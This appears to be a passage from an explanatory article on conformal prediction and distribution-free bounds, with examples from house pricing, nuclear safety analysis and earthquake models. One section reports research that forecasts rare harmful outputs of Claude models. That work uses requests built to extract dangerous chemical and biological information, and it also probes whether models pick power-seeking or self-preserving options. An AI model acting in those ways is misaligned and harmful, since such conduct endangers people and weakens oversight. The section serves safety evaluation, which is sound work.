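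*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* shows that any method with coverage of at least 1 − ε at confidence 1 − δ also has marginal coverage of at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ). For 90% coverage at 95% confidence, this minimum is 85.5%, which is loose for split conformal prediction. With 100 calibration examples, the threshold at rank 96 has a marginal coverage of 96/101, or 95.0%, because a threshold that reaches 90% coverage for most calibration sets exceeds it on average.

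The batch bound lies between these two guarantees and is the better choice when the number of predictions is known and small. Keeping the rank at 19, a user can say with 90.5% confidence that at least eight of the next ten houses' sets will contain the true price. Neither the average coverage of 90.5% nor the long-run minimum of 82% directly describes those ten houses.

If more labelled data are available after calibration, the user can also measure the coverage of the threshold that calibration chose. Zwart recommends this audit for a fixed rule because exact binomial inference then applies. For example, if the sets contain the truth in 180 of 200 independent audit cases, that threshold's coverage is at least 86% with 95% confidence. The audit can also measure how often the sets contain a single label, which matters because Zwart found that calibration choices with similar coverage can behave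 materially differently in use.

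## Can one guarantee cover several quantiles, or the batch average?

Each limit so far holds for a single choice of m, β and α, made before anyone looks at the calibration losses. A bank may want one limit on half of the errors and another on most of them, and an insurer cares about the total loss, which depends on every case in the batch.

### Picking a point after seeing the curve

The confidence at each point on the LAL-curve of Hult and colleagues applies only if the user chose that point before seeing the calibration errors. Suppose 10% of all houses are difficult, meaning that their errors are above $100,000. A user with 20 calibration errors and one house to price plans to quote the largest calibration error, at 95.2% confidence, if it is below $100,000. This happens only when the calibration set contains no difficult houses, which is true of 12% of calibration sets. In those cases,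 the next house is difficult with probability 0.1, and if it isn't, its error is still the largest of the 21 with probability 1/21. Its error therefore exceeds the quoted limit with probability 0.1 + 0.9/21, or 14.3%, which is three times the 4.8% implied by the stated confidence.

A weaker guarantee still holds if a user limits the choice to ranks 19 and 20 beforehand and then picks one after seeing the data. For fixed m and β, any loss above the 20th calibration error is also above the 19th, so the user can claim the 90.5% confidence of rank 19, averaged over all calibration sets.

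Limits for different values of β don't nest like this. Suppose the model is about to price ten houses. At 90% confidence, the limit for at least five of the ten errors is $35,000 (rank 15), and the limit for at least eight is $85,000 (rank 19). The first limit fails with probability 7.1%, the second with probability 9.5%, and at least one of the two with probability 13.9%. Someone who publishes both, or looks at both and quotes the more impressive one, therefore can't claim 90% confidence.

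The simple fix is to divide α among the limits, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The probability that at least one of several statements fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so two limits at 95% confidence hold together with probability at least 90%. Here the correction raises the limits to $41,000 and $140,000. The limits become looser as more values of β share α. If 20 values share an α of 10%, each gets 0.5% and so needs 99.5% confidence, but for eight of the ten houses even the largest calibration error gives only 97.0%.

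### Counting the ranks jointly

Dividing α ignores the overlap between failures, since a batch of unusually difficult houses tends to break both limits at once. The counting argument can include this overlap. Ten future errors can fall among the 21 gaps around the calibration errors in C(30, 10) = 30,045,015 equally likely ways, and the joint confidence of two limits is the share of those ways in which both hold.

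| Limit for 5 of 10 | Limit for 8 of 10 | Probability that both hold |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 (rank 15) | $85,000 (rank 19) | 86.1% |
| $41,000 (rank 16) | $140,000 (rank 20) | 93.9% |
| $35,000 (rank 15) | $140,000 (rank 20) | 90.9% |
| $60,000 (rank 18) | $85,000 (rank 19) | 90.3% |

The second row comes from dividing α equally. The third has a smaller limit for half of the errors and still reaches 90%. The fourth also reaches 90% and suits a user who cares more about the worse errors. The user has to choose between these rows before seeing the losses, because choosing a row means choosing the ranks.

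*Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2025) gives this count for any number of quantiles, with both lower and upper limits. The procedure starts from the calibration ranks where the future quantiles should fall on average and widens a band around all of them until enough arrangements lie inside. In a simulation with 200 calibration outcomes and a batch of 40, the joint limits on the two quartiles had coverage close to the target. Dividing α among all 40 outcomes gave limits that included every possible value.

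### One bound for every rank

Gazin and colleagues bound, for every calibration loss at once, the share of the batch's losses above it. A user can therefore see all the bounds before choosing a threshold. The expected share of future losses above the k-th smallest calibration loss is (n+1−k)/(n+1). They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the actual shares are at most λ above their expected values, where λ depends only on n, m and δ. The proof applies the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sample's distribution is likely to be from the true one, first to the calibration losses and then to the batch.

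Suppose a company has 1,000 calibration errors and 1,000 houses to price, and will not quote an error limit above $50,000. It has 870 calibration errors at or below $50,000. The expected share of future errors above the 870th smallest is 131/1,001, or 13.1%. At 90% confidence λ is about 6.2 percentage points, so the company can say with that confidence that at most 19.3% of the next 1,000 errors will be above $50,000, even though it chose the rank by looking at the data.

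If it had fixed the rank in advance, a margin of about two points would have been enough. Part of the difference comes from using the same λ at every rank, although shares vary less near 0% and 100% than near 50%. Gazin and colleagues suggest simulating the Pólya urn to get a tighter margin, or fitting margins of other shapes. The formula is of little use in small samples. For 20 calibration errors and ten new houses, λ is 53 points.

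### Every label in a batch

A user may need all m labels to be right at once, as when a classifier reads the five digits of a zip code. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification*, construct a list of candidate codes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, for a chosen α. Each candidate digit gets a p-value, the share of calibration scores (counting the digit's own) that are at least as bad as the digit's own score. Dividing α equally among the five digits would keep every code whose five p-values are all above α/5.

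The Simes test is an alternative to the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by m. It sorts a candidate code's m p-values, one per digit, multiplies the smallest by m, the second smallest by m/2, the third by m/3 and so on, and keeps the code if the lowest result is above α. Several moderately implausible digits can then rule out a code that none of them would rule out alone. For one handwritten zip code at 95% confidence, Bonferroni left eight candidates and Simes left six. The code 06554 had a combined p-value of 0.065 under Bonferroni and 0.038 under Simes, so only Simes excluded it. The Simes list is never longer, because the Simes p-value is the minimum of several terms, one of which is the Bonferroni p-value.

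The list also bounds the number of items of each class in the batch, which is useful for counting animals in photographs. These guarantees assume independent examples.

### The average of a capped loss

A limit on most of the losses becomes a limit on their average if no loss can exceed a known cap B. When the guarantee holds, at least a fraction β of the batch is at or below ℓ, and the rest is at or below B, so

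batch average ≤ β·ℓ + (1 − β)·B.

The bound on the batch average follows from the quantile bound by arithmetic, so the confidence remains 1 − α. With β = 0.9, ℓ = 0.2 and losses of at most 1, the average is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

The formula assumes that every allowed miss reaches the cap. For the ten houses, with a cap of $500,000 and eight errors within $85,000, it bounds the average error at $168,000, of which $100,000 comes from the two misses. A joint guarantee that five errors are within $60,000 and eight within $85,000 lowers the bound slightly, to $155,500, at 90.3% confidence. Both bounds are far above the calibration average of $29,850.

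### Batch Predictive Inference

Lee and colleagues' method bounds the average more directly. It also bounds any other summary of the batch that can't fall when a loss rises, such as a quantile, an average that leaves out the extremes, or the proportion of losses above a threshold.

The method gives each future loss a rank, the position of the smallest calibration loss at or above it. With 20 calibration errors, a future error above all of them has rank 21. If two future errors have ranks 12 and 18, their average is at most the average of the 12th and 18th calibration errors, ($23,000 + $60,000)/2 = $41,500. All 231 possible pairs of ranks are equally likely. The user orders the pairs from best to worst, discards just under a share α of them, starting with the worst, and reports the highest average among the pairs that remain.

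The order can't depend on the calibration losses. If the user discarded the pairs with the highest 10% of the 231 averages, the choice of remaining pairs would depend on those losses, and they would no longer have a 90% chance of containing the true one. The usual suggestion for an average is to order the pairs by the sum of their ranks. Another is to order them by losses from a separate sample.

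The order matters a great deal when losses have a long tail. Ordering the pairs of house-price errors by rank sum discards 20 pairs but keeps (13, 21), in which the second error is above every calibration error. The limit is then $263,000 with a cap of $500,000, and infinite without a cap. If the pairs are instead ordered by their larger rank, then by their smaller one, the user can discard all 21 pairs that contain rank 21, along with (20, 20) and (19, 20). The worst remaining pair is (18, 20), which gives a limit of $100,000 on the average of the next two errors at 90% confidence, without a cap.

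### Computing the limit

For n = 200 and m = 100, the number of rank combinations has 82 digits, which is too many to list. Lee and colleagues prove that finding the limit for general summaries and orders is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known. They show that such a method would solve the vertex cover problem, which asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link. The problem is hard because any summary and any order are allowed, so the search for the worst remaining combination can encode hard problems such as vertex cover.

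Dynamic programming can compute a bound on the batch average. If the largest of m ranks is a and all the ranks add up to s, the other m − 1 ranks are at most a and add up to s − a. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem for one loss, then two, then three, storing each answer for reuse. One pass counts the combinations with each rank sum to find where to cut off the worst share α. A second pass finds the highest total loss among the remaining combinations.

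The general version of the algorithm is the better one to program, because the recursions printed for the plain sum contain two errors. Their counting step lets the other ranks exceed a, which counts some combinations twice, and their second step omits the loss it should add.

When only one quantile is bounded, combinations that give it the same rank have the same limit, so the method reduces to the rank that Hult and colleagues use. Lee and colleagues also prove that no lower fixed rank is valid for every distribution.

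They tested this case on simulated data with 20 features, using a random forest as the model, 200 calibration examples and batches of 100. They aimed to cover at least 90 of the 100 outcomes and repeated the experiment 500 times.

| Method | Average share covered | Batches with at least 90% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction at 90% | 90.2% | 61.0% |
| Batch method, α = 10% | 93.7% | 92.8% |
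| Batch method, α = 5% | 94.7% | 96.6% |
| Batch method, α = 1% | 96.6% | 99.4% |

The batch method met its target at every level, but its intervals were wider. Results for an average are less precise. A simulated trial tested a bound on the average outcome that ten treated patients would have had without treatment. With a 90% target and estimated treatment probabilities, the bound held in 98.6% of runs. It is conservative for most distributions because it has to hold for the least favourable one.

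### Splitting the calibration data into blocks

A simpler way to bound a batch average is to cut the calibration set into blocks of size m and average each block. These averages and the future one are exchangeable, so ordinary conformal prediction applies to them. The 20 houses form ten pairs, and the largest of the ten averages bounds the next pair's average with probability 10/11, or 90.9%. This limit depends on how the analyst pairs the houses. It is $71,000 if the $140,000 error is paired with the $2,000 one and no other pair averages more, and $112,500 if that error is paired with the $85,000 one.

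Lee and colleagues criticise this approach because it needs n to be much larger than m. A finite limit requires at least 1/α − 1 blocks of m calibration losses, so a batch of 100 at 90% confidence needs 900. The criticism is right for quantiles and capped losses, where the rank method works with far fewer calibration losses. It is weaker for the average of an uncapped loss, because no method can work with fewer.

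To see why, suppose exactly one of the n + m losses is extremely large and every order is equally likely. With probability m/(n+m), that loss falls in the batch and the calibration set contains only ordinary losses. Any finite limit computed from the calibration set then fails if the extreme loss is large enough. A limit that is always finite therefore requires m/(n+m) ≤ α, the same condition as for blocks. At 90% confidence, 20 calibration houses are enough for a batch of two but not three.

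### No useful bound on the population average

The population average is the limiting case as m goes to infinity and m/(n+m) approaches 1. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result from a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage. Any upper bound on the mean that is valid with probability 1 − δ for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

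Suppose one house in 1,000 produces an error of $1 billion. These errors add $1 million to the average, yet 98% of calibration sets of 20 houses contain none of them. A large enough rare error would push the average above any given bound without changing what those calibration sets look like.

Bounding the average requires an assumption about the tail of the loss distribution. Besides a cap on the losses, Bates and colleagues consider a limit on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. They also tested the normal approximation, which nearly reached its stated confidence for light-tailed losses but fell far short for heavy-tailed ones.

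### Controlling the average risk

In many applications, the user can reduce the loss by making the model's answers more cautious. Bates and colleagues describe a model that returns a set of possible diagnoses for a brain scan, where leaving out a stroke has a loss of 100 and leaving out a normal result has a loss of 0.1. Larger sets have lower losses. The aim is to choose a set size that keeps the average loss in the population below a target, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set.

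The procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the average loss at every set size and chooses the smallest size such that the bound is below the target there and at all larger sizes. Although this choice is made after seeing all the bounds, it doesn't require dividing δ among the sizes. Let λ* be the size at which the true average loss equals the target. If the true average loss at the chosen size exceeds the target, that size must be below λ*, because the loss can only fall as the sets grow. The bound at λ* must then be below the target, and therefore wrong. Since λ* doesn't depend on the data, this happens with probability at most δ.

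Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes a weaker promise in return for smaller sets. It bounds the expected loss of the next case, averaged over calibration sets as well. The user chooses the smallest set size for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1)

is at most the target. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is split conformal prediction.

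One of the 2021 experiments used 4,000 calibration photographs and a target loss of 10%, where the loss was the share of a photograph's correct labels that the model left out. Conformal risk control would allow an average calibration loss of up to 9.98%. A high-probability guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality at 90% confidence would require less than 8.3%, although Bates and colleagues recommend a sharper inequality that adapts to the variance. The two guarantees differ in the same way as marginal and calibration-conditional coverage.

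### Bounding quantiles and tail averages together

Snell and colleagues bound the whole loss distribution of a population. For each calibration loss, their method gives a lower bound on the share of the population with losses at or below it, and all n bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. These bounds also give an upper bound on any weighted average of the loss quantiles, including one the user chooses later. One such average is the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst 1 − β of cases.

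For the 20 houses, the simplest version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and subtracts 0.24 from each observed share at 90% confidence. This bounds the median error at $35,000, compared with $30,000 for a bound on the median alone, and the 70% quantile at $85,000. The method gives no information above the 76% quantile, so only the cap bounds the average of the worst fifth. The bound on the mean is about $149,000, almost the same as with Hoeffding's inequality.

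Snell and colleagues replace this inequality with the Berk–Jones statistic, which is more sensitive in the tails, and develop a truncated version that concentrates its power on the part of the distribution the user cares about. A user who compares several models on the same data divides δ among them. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies the method to language model prompts. For each candidate prompt, it bounds measures such as the average loss among the worst-off 15% of the population.

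| Method | What it bounds | Future cases | Source of the randomness | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-α limit | one quantile | next m | calibration set and batch | exchangeable |
| Uniform rank bound | share above every calibration loss | next m | calibration set and batch | exchangeable |
| Batch predictive inference | one chosen summary, such as the average | next m | calibration set and batch | exchangeable |
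| Conformal risk control | expected loss | next one | calibration set and next case | exchangeable |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | average loss | population | calibration set | independent |
| Quantile risk control | quantiles, mean and tail averages together | population | calibration set | independent |

### A Bayesian reading

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025), by Jake Snell and Thomas Griffiths, treats the average loss as the area under the quantile function, which rises from the smallest loss to the largest when plotted against the share of the population. Estimating that area from a few known heights is numerical integration, or quadrature. The 20 calibration errors are heights on the curve, but their horizontal positions are unknown.

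These positions divide the population into 21 shares. If the losses are independent and come from a continuous distribution, every division into 21 shares is equally likely, whatever the distribution. Replacing each loss with the calibration error at the top of its gap, or with the cap if it falls in the last gap, gives an upper bound on the mean in which only the shares are unknown.

With a cap of $500,000, the expected value of this upper bound is ($597,000 + $500,000)/21, or about $52,200, which conformal risk control compares with its target. Snell and Griffiths argue for using the whole distribution of the bound instead of its expected value. The bound's 90% quantile is about $82,000, which shows how much worse the average might be. This probability is over the unknown shares, with the 20 errors held fixed, so the Bayesian argument alone does not establish that the limit will hold for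 90% of repeated calibration sets.

The cap still contributes $23,800 of the $52,200. If the largest possible error were $5 million instead of $500,000, the expected value would rise to about $266,500 with the same calibration data.

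## How much calibration data do rare, severe failures require?

When a single prediction could be disastrous, the bound needs to hold for every future loss. The largest of n calibration losses is an upper bound on all m future losses with probability n/(n+m), since each of the n + m losses is equally likely to be the largest. For 95% confidence, n must be at least 19m. A hospital with 30 future patients needs 570 calibration cases, and a company with 10,000 calibration cases can cover a batch of only 526 predictions.

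### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 10,000 requests, finds no failures and then lets it answer a million more. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the largest calibration loss is 0, so using it as the bound means claiming that none of the next million answers will fail. The formula gives a confidence of 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%, for that claim.

With a two-valued loss, ties can raise the true confidence above this figure, but not by much here. Suppose each request independently has a 1 in 217,000 chance of causing a failure. Then all 10,000 tests pass with probability 95.5%, and the next million requests include at least one failure with probability 99%. A company that promises no failures in the next million requests whenever all 10,000 tests pass would make the promise and break it 94.5% of the time.

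The clean tests do support the weaker claim, at 95% confidence, that the long-run failure rate is at most 0.03%. A rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 failures in a million uses.

### Allowing some misses

The requirement falls quickly if the user accepts a few misses. The guarantee then fails only when at least r = m − ⌈mβ⌉ + 1 losses exceed the limit. With the largest calibration loss as the limit, the probability of this is the product of fractions that gave the smallest possible α,

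m/(n+m) × (m−1)/(n+m−1) × … × (m−r+1)/(n+m−r+1).

The minimum calibration size is the smallest n for which this product is at most α. For an endless stream, the condition becomes βⁿ ≤ α, because the limit fails only if all n calibration losses fall below the β-quantile. The table gives the minimum for 95% confidence.

| Batch | β = 95% | β = 99% | β = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 19 | 19 | 19 |
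| Largest batch with no allowed miss | 361 (m = 19) | 1,881 (m = 99) | 18,981 (m = 999) |
| Smallest batch with one allowed miss | 68 (m = 20) | 346 (m = 100) | 3,471 (m = 1,000) |
| Endless stream | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |

Adding one prediction to a batch of 19 cuts the number of calibration cases required from 361 to 68, because one miss is allowed in a batch of 20 but not in a batch of 19. For large batches of m predictions, the minimum at 95% confidence is roughly 19m calibration cases if no misses are allowed and 3.5m if one is. A batch of a million predictions would require 19 million calibration cases with no misses allowed, 3.5 million with one, about 350,000 with nine and about 30,000 with 99.

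For an endless stream of predictions, the minimum is close to ln(1/α)/(1 − β) calibration examples, or 3/(1 − β) at 95% confidence. A failure that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as much data, but going from 95% to 99% confidence for β = 99.9% only raises the minimum from 2,995 to 4,603.

Two-sided intervals follow the same pattern. Entropic Thoughts' *Wilks’ Tolerance Intervals* uses the example of round-trip signal times between Sweden and New Zealand. The interval from the smallest to the largest measurement contains 90% of these times with 95% confidence after 46 measurements, and with 99.9% confidence after 89. An upper limit alone needs 29 measurements for 95% confidence. A program only has to store the count and the extremes so far, and it can stop once the count reaches the minimum.

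These minimums apply separately to each group that needs its own limit. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe aircraft designers who want to know the error of a model's stress predictions in each region of the aircraft, but their costly data sets contain few examples from some regions. Ten regions with a 95% target at 95% confidence need 59 cases each, or 590 in total, and extra cases in one region don't make up for a shortage in another.

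### The 59-run rule

Nuclear safety analysts use the figure of 59 to decide how many accidents to simulate. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a broken pipe drains the water that cools the reactor core. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) explains that the analysis has to show, with a probability of at least 95%, that the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel rods stays at or below 1,200 °C. The usual regulatory standard also requires 95% confidence. *Review of Higher Order Wilks' Method to Identify Code-based Maximum Parameter Value* (Hong and Woo, 2012) says Wilks's method is popular partly because there is a sound statistical case that it meets that standard.

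A computer program simulates the accident, but its inputs are uncertain, so analysts give each one a range and a distribution. They run the program 59 times, drawing new random values for the inputs each time, and record the peak temperature of each run. If the hottest run stays below 1,200 °C, they can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all possible runs would too. The peak temperature acts as the loss, and the 59 runs act as the calibration set for an endless stream of future runs. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which matters when each run is slow.

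The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends combining a realistic simulation with an evaluation of its uncertainty as one way to demonstrate adequate safety margins, an approach covered in its *Best Estimate Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2008). Porter (2019), in *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, attributes the recent popularity of Wilks's method in the nuclear industry to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation.

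### The dispute over the sample maximum

The largest value in 59 runs can vary widely from one sample to the next. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) imitated a simulator's output with random draws from a skewed distribution whose 95% quantile was 27.73. They used samples of 58 runs, which give 94.9% confidence that the largest value exceeds that quantile, and noted that analysts use 59 in practice. The largest value in their first sample was 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples of 58. The largest values in these samples ranged from 22.62 to 132.27, and 224 of them were above 45. They concluded that the method needs a larger safety margin.

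The guarantee also held in their experiment, where the largest value was above the true 95% quantile in 949 of the 1,000 samples, against an expected 950. The figure of 224 is unsurprising, because Pál and Makai prove that, for any continuous distribution, the number of repeats whose maximum exceeds the first sample's is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,000. The method doesn't guarantee that a repeat will give a lower maximum, only that the maximum will probably cover 95% of runs.

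The noise matters more when judging a particular reactor. Pál and Makai also drew four samples of 100 from the same distribution and assumed a hypothetical technical limit of 40. The largest values were 33.25, 38.28, 35.88 and 53.05, so three samples would pass and one would fail, although about 99.1% of the distribution lies below 40. Under the 59-run rule, this acceptable system would fail about 40% of the time.

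Analysts can reduce these false alarms by running more simulations and using a lower-ranked result as the limit. The second largest of 93 runs and the third largest of 124 also cover 95% of runs with 95% confidence. In the same example, the system would fail about 20% of the time with 93 runs and under 10% with 124. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2014) compared Wilks's limits with a direct Monte Carlo calculation for a loss-of-coolant accident. They found that the limit from the largest run fluctuated as much as the uncertainty it was meant to bound, and advised using a result ranked below the second largest. Porter discusses when a result below the maximum may be necessary.

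The sample maximum is also too high on average. The largest of 59 runs covers 98.3% of the distribution on average, and the third largest of 124 covers 97.6%. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (2017), from Idaho National Laboratory, also found the limits conservative, and less so with more runs. Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, disputes that the method is as ideal as it appears. The 59-run rule is still valid and needs the fewest runs of any valid rule, but its limit is higher and less stable than those of rules that use more runs.

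Pál and Makai proposed a sign test instead, which counts the runs below the technical limit and puts a confidence bound on the share of all possible runs that stay below it. For a single output, this is equivalent to comparing one of the largest results with the limit, because at least 99 of 100 runs are below the limit exactly when the 99th smallest result is. The sign test is convenient when a simulation has several outputs, since a run can count as a success only if every output is acceptable. Their table of required successes uses a normal approximation that is too lenient in places. It lists 108 successes in 110 runs as enough, but a system with exactly 95% acceptable runs would do at least that well 8.3% of the time, more than the 5% allowed.

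Even a correct 95%/95% result allows up to one run in twenty to exceed the limit. Showing with the same confidence that at most one run in a million exceeds it would take about 3 million runs.

### Data for precise coverage

The minimum calibration size guarantees only that a finite limit exists. A limit that covers close to the intended share, without much excess, takes far more data. With 29 calibration losses, one can set an upper limit for at least 90% of an endless stream at 95% confidence. Marques F. calculated that keeping long-run coverage within one percentage point of 90%, with 95% probability, takes 3,448. The same paper gives the sizes for other targets and tolerances, also with 95% probability.

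| Target coverage | Within 5 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 241 | 6,142 | 24,581 |
| 90% | 128 | 3,448 | 13,821 |
| 95% | 29 | 1,806 | 7,278 |

Halving the tolerance takes about four times as much data, because the spread of the coverage is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Higher targets seem to need less data only because the tolerance is a fixed number of percentage points, which is a larger share of the misses allowed at a higher target. One point is a tenth of the misses allowed at 90% and a fifth of those allowed at 95%. At a target of 99.9%, a user might want the miss rate to be between 0.05% and 0.15%. By the normal approximation, that takes about 15,000 calibration losses, five times the minimum of 2,995.

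### Why no limit lies beyond the worst loss seen

If the calibration set is smaller than the minimum size, the limit of Hult and colleagues is the top of the loss range. A cleverer method might seem able to give a lower limit, such as twice the largest calibration loss.

No method can do this for every loss distribution. This follows from the argument used earlier to rule out finite limits on the average of an uncapped loss, with r enormous losses instead of one. The product above is the probability that all r fall in the batch, in which case any finite limit fails if they are large enough. With 67 calibration losses, a batch of 20 and β = 95%, r is 2 and the probability is 20/87 × 19/86, or 5.1%. No method that always gives a finite limit can therefore guarantee 95% confidence in this case, while the rank method can with 68 calibration losses.

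If the losses are capped, the limit is finite but uninformative, so a useful limit above the largest calibration loss requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme-value theory offers such an assumption. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows, after rescaling, one of three types of distribution. If an analyst knows which type applies, they can use the highest values in a small sample to estimate the maximum of a much larger one.

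Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict harmful outputs that a test would miss. They call the probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Because a language model's answers are partly random, the same request may get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. One harmless answer doesn't show whether a request's elicitation probability is 0.1% or zero, so measuring these probabilities provides more information per test request.

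Their method works as follows.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/N, where N is the number of requests in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

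The straight line follows if the largest scores have the Gumbel distribution, one of the three types. The score at a share of 1/N is −(ln N + b)/a, although the paper prints −b in place of +b. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with scaling laws for training language models, in which the logarithm of the model's loss changes linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. They reason that searching through more requests is similar to more training, and they check the analogy by experiment.

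For example, suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the one at the top 1% has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one at the top 0.1% has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, as rarity increases tenfold, and on the fitted line it shrinks by a third of its current size with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. If the top 0.1% had been at 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be about 0.3%, so a modest change in one of the highest test values changes the forecast almost sixfold.

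### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 requests designed to extract information about each. They measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model but leaves out other wordings of the same information. They used up to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions.

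They measured the error as the average gap between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Error, Gumbel tail | Error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
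| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of 50. The forecasts improved with more test data. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, compared with 86% of those that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. Forecasts of the share of requests above a chosen probability were much better, and they covered cases where the tests had found no such requests. Averaging over many test sets improved them by a further factor of two, but a developer usually has only one.

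In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The researchers also tested whether particular instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. On questions where no test instruction had produced the unwanted choice, the method's forecast probabilities had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the normal curve.

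### What extrapolation gains and gives up

With 900 calibration requests and 90,000 future ones, the largest calibration value bounds all the future values with only 1% confidence. At 95% confidence, the rank method limits the number that exceed it to about 300, but not by how much they exceed it. The Gumbel line estimates how bad the single worst request will be, usually within a factor of ten.

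That estimate has no stated confidence level. The true maximum exceeded the forecast in 34% of cases, which is better than the normal curve's 72% but would be too high for a limit at 90% confidence. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work, along with a test of whether the data fit the chosen distribution type.

Extrapolation can also miss a failure that has a separate cause. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers harmful behaviour. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of not including the phrase, and a line fitted to ordinary requests would not reflect it. The next 90,000 requests would include it with probability 83%. Extrapolation works only if the mechanism behind the ten worst test requests also produces the worst ones in deployment. The experiments went no further than a thousandfold increase in scale, and companies answer far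 more than 100,000 requests.

The rank method can also bound the forecasting error. If a 20th substance were exchangeable with the 19 in the experiment, the largest of the 19 forecasting errors would bound the 20th with probability 19/20, or 95%. The researchers picked their substances deliberately, so exchangeability is doubtful. A developer who recorded forecasts and outcomes for many behaviours could make a better case for it, and would need at least 19 behaviours to reach 95% confidence.

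## What do such bounds reveal when models are evaluated?

Evaluators usually report one number per model, the average held-out loss. Hult and colleagues propose also plotting the LAL-curve, which gives the limit for every α.

### Reading the curve

The horizontal axis is the limit and the vertical axis is α. For a single prediction, the curve drops by 1/(n+1) at each calibration loss. With the 20 houses, α is 28.6% at $35,000, 9.5% at $85,000 and 4.8% at $140,000. The curve can't go below 4.8%, because 20 errors aren't enough for a finite limit at more than 95.2% confidence.

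Five of the 20 errors, or 25%, are above $35,000. The curve's height there is (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), because it counts one imaginary loss above all the others. That extra loss hardly matters when there are thousands of calibration losses. If the losses are independent draws, the curve then approaches the complementary distribution function, which gives the share of all future losses above each value. Someone with a large calibration set can therefore read the tail from the plot, since the curve reaches a height of 2% at about the loss that 2% of future cases exceed. In simulations by Hult and colleagues, the average limit was above the true quantile for small n and approached it as n grew.

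Curves for larger batches have to be read differently. For an endless stream with β = 80%, every point on the curve bounds the same number, the 80% quantile, at a different confidence. With more calibration data, the curve approaches a vertical drop at that quantile, whatever the tail looks like. Such a steep curve therefore doesn't mean that large errors are rare. To see the tail, the evaluator has to plot curves for several values of β.

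### Earthquake counts

Hult and colleagues used the curve to compare two models of how many earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more occur worldwide in a month. They had 120 monthly counts between 2012 and 2022, fitted both models to 100 randomly chosen months and kept the other 20 for calibration. A Poisson model has one parameter, so the variance of the counts must equal their mean. A negative binomial model has a second parameter that allows a larger variance, which suits earthquakes because big ones set off aftershocks. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual count, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

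The average calibration loss was 5.69 nats for the Poisson model and 4.78 for the negative binomial. The gap of 0.91 nats means the negative binomial model assigned the actual counts about 2.5 times as much probability, on geometric average. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the negative log-likelihood plus 2 per parameter, was 1,926 for the Poisson model and 1,016 for the negative binomial. Lower is better on both.

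The curve led to the same choice, but it also showed where the models differed. The Poisson model's losses in its worst months were much larger, and Hult and colleagues point to the hardest 20% of months as where the negative binomial fits better.

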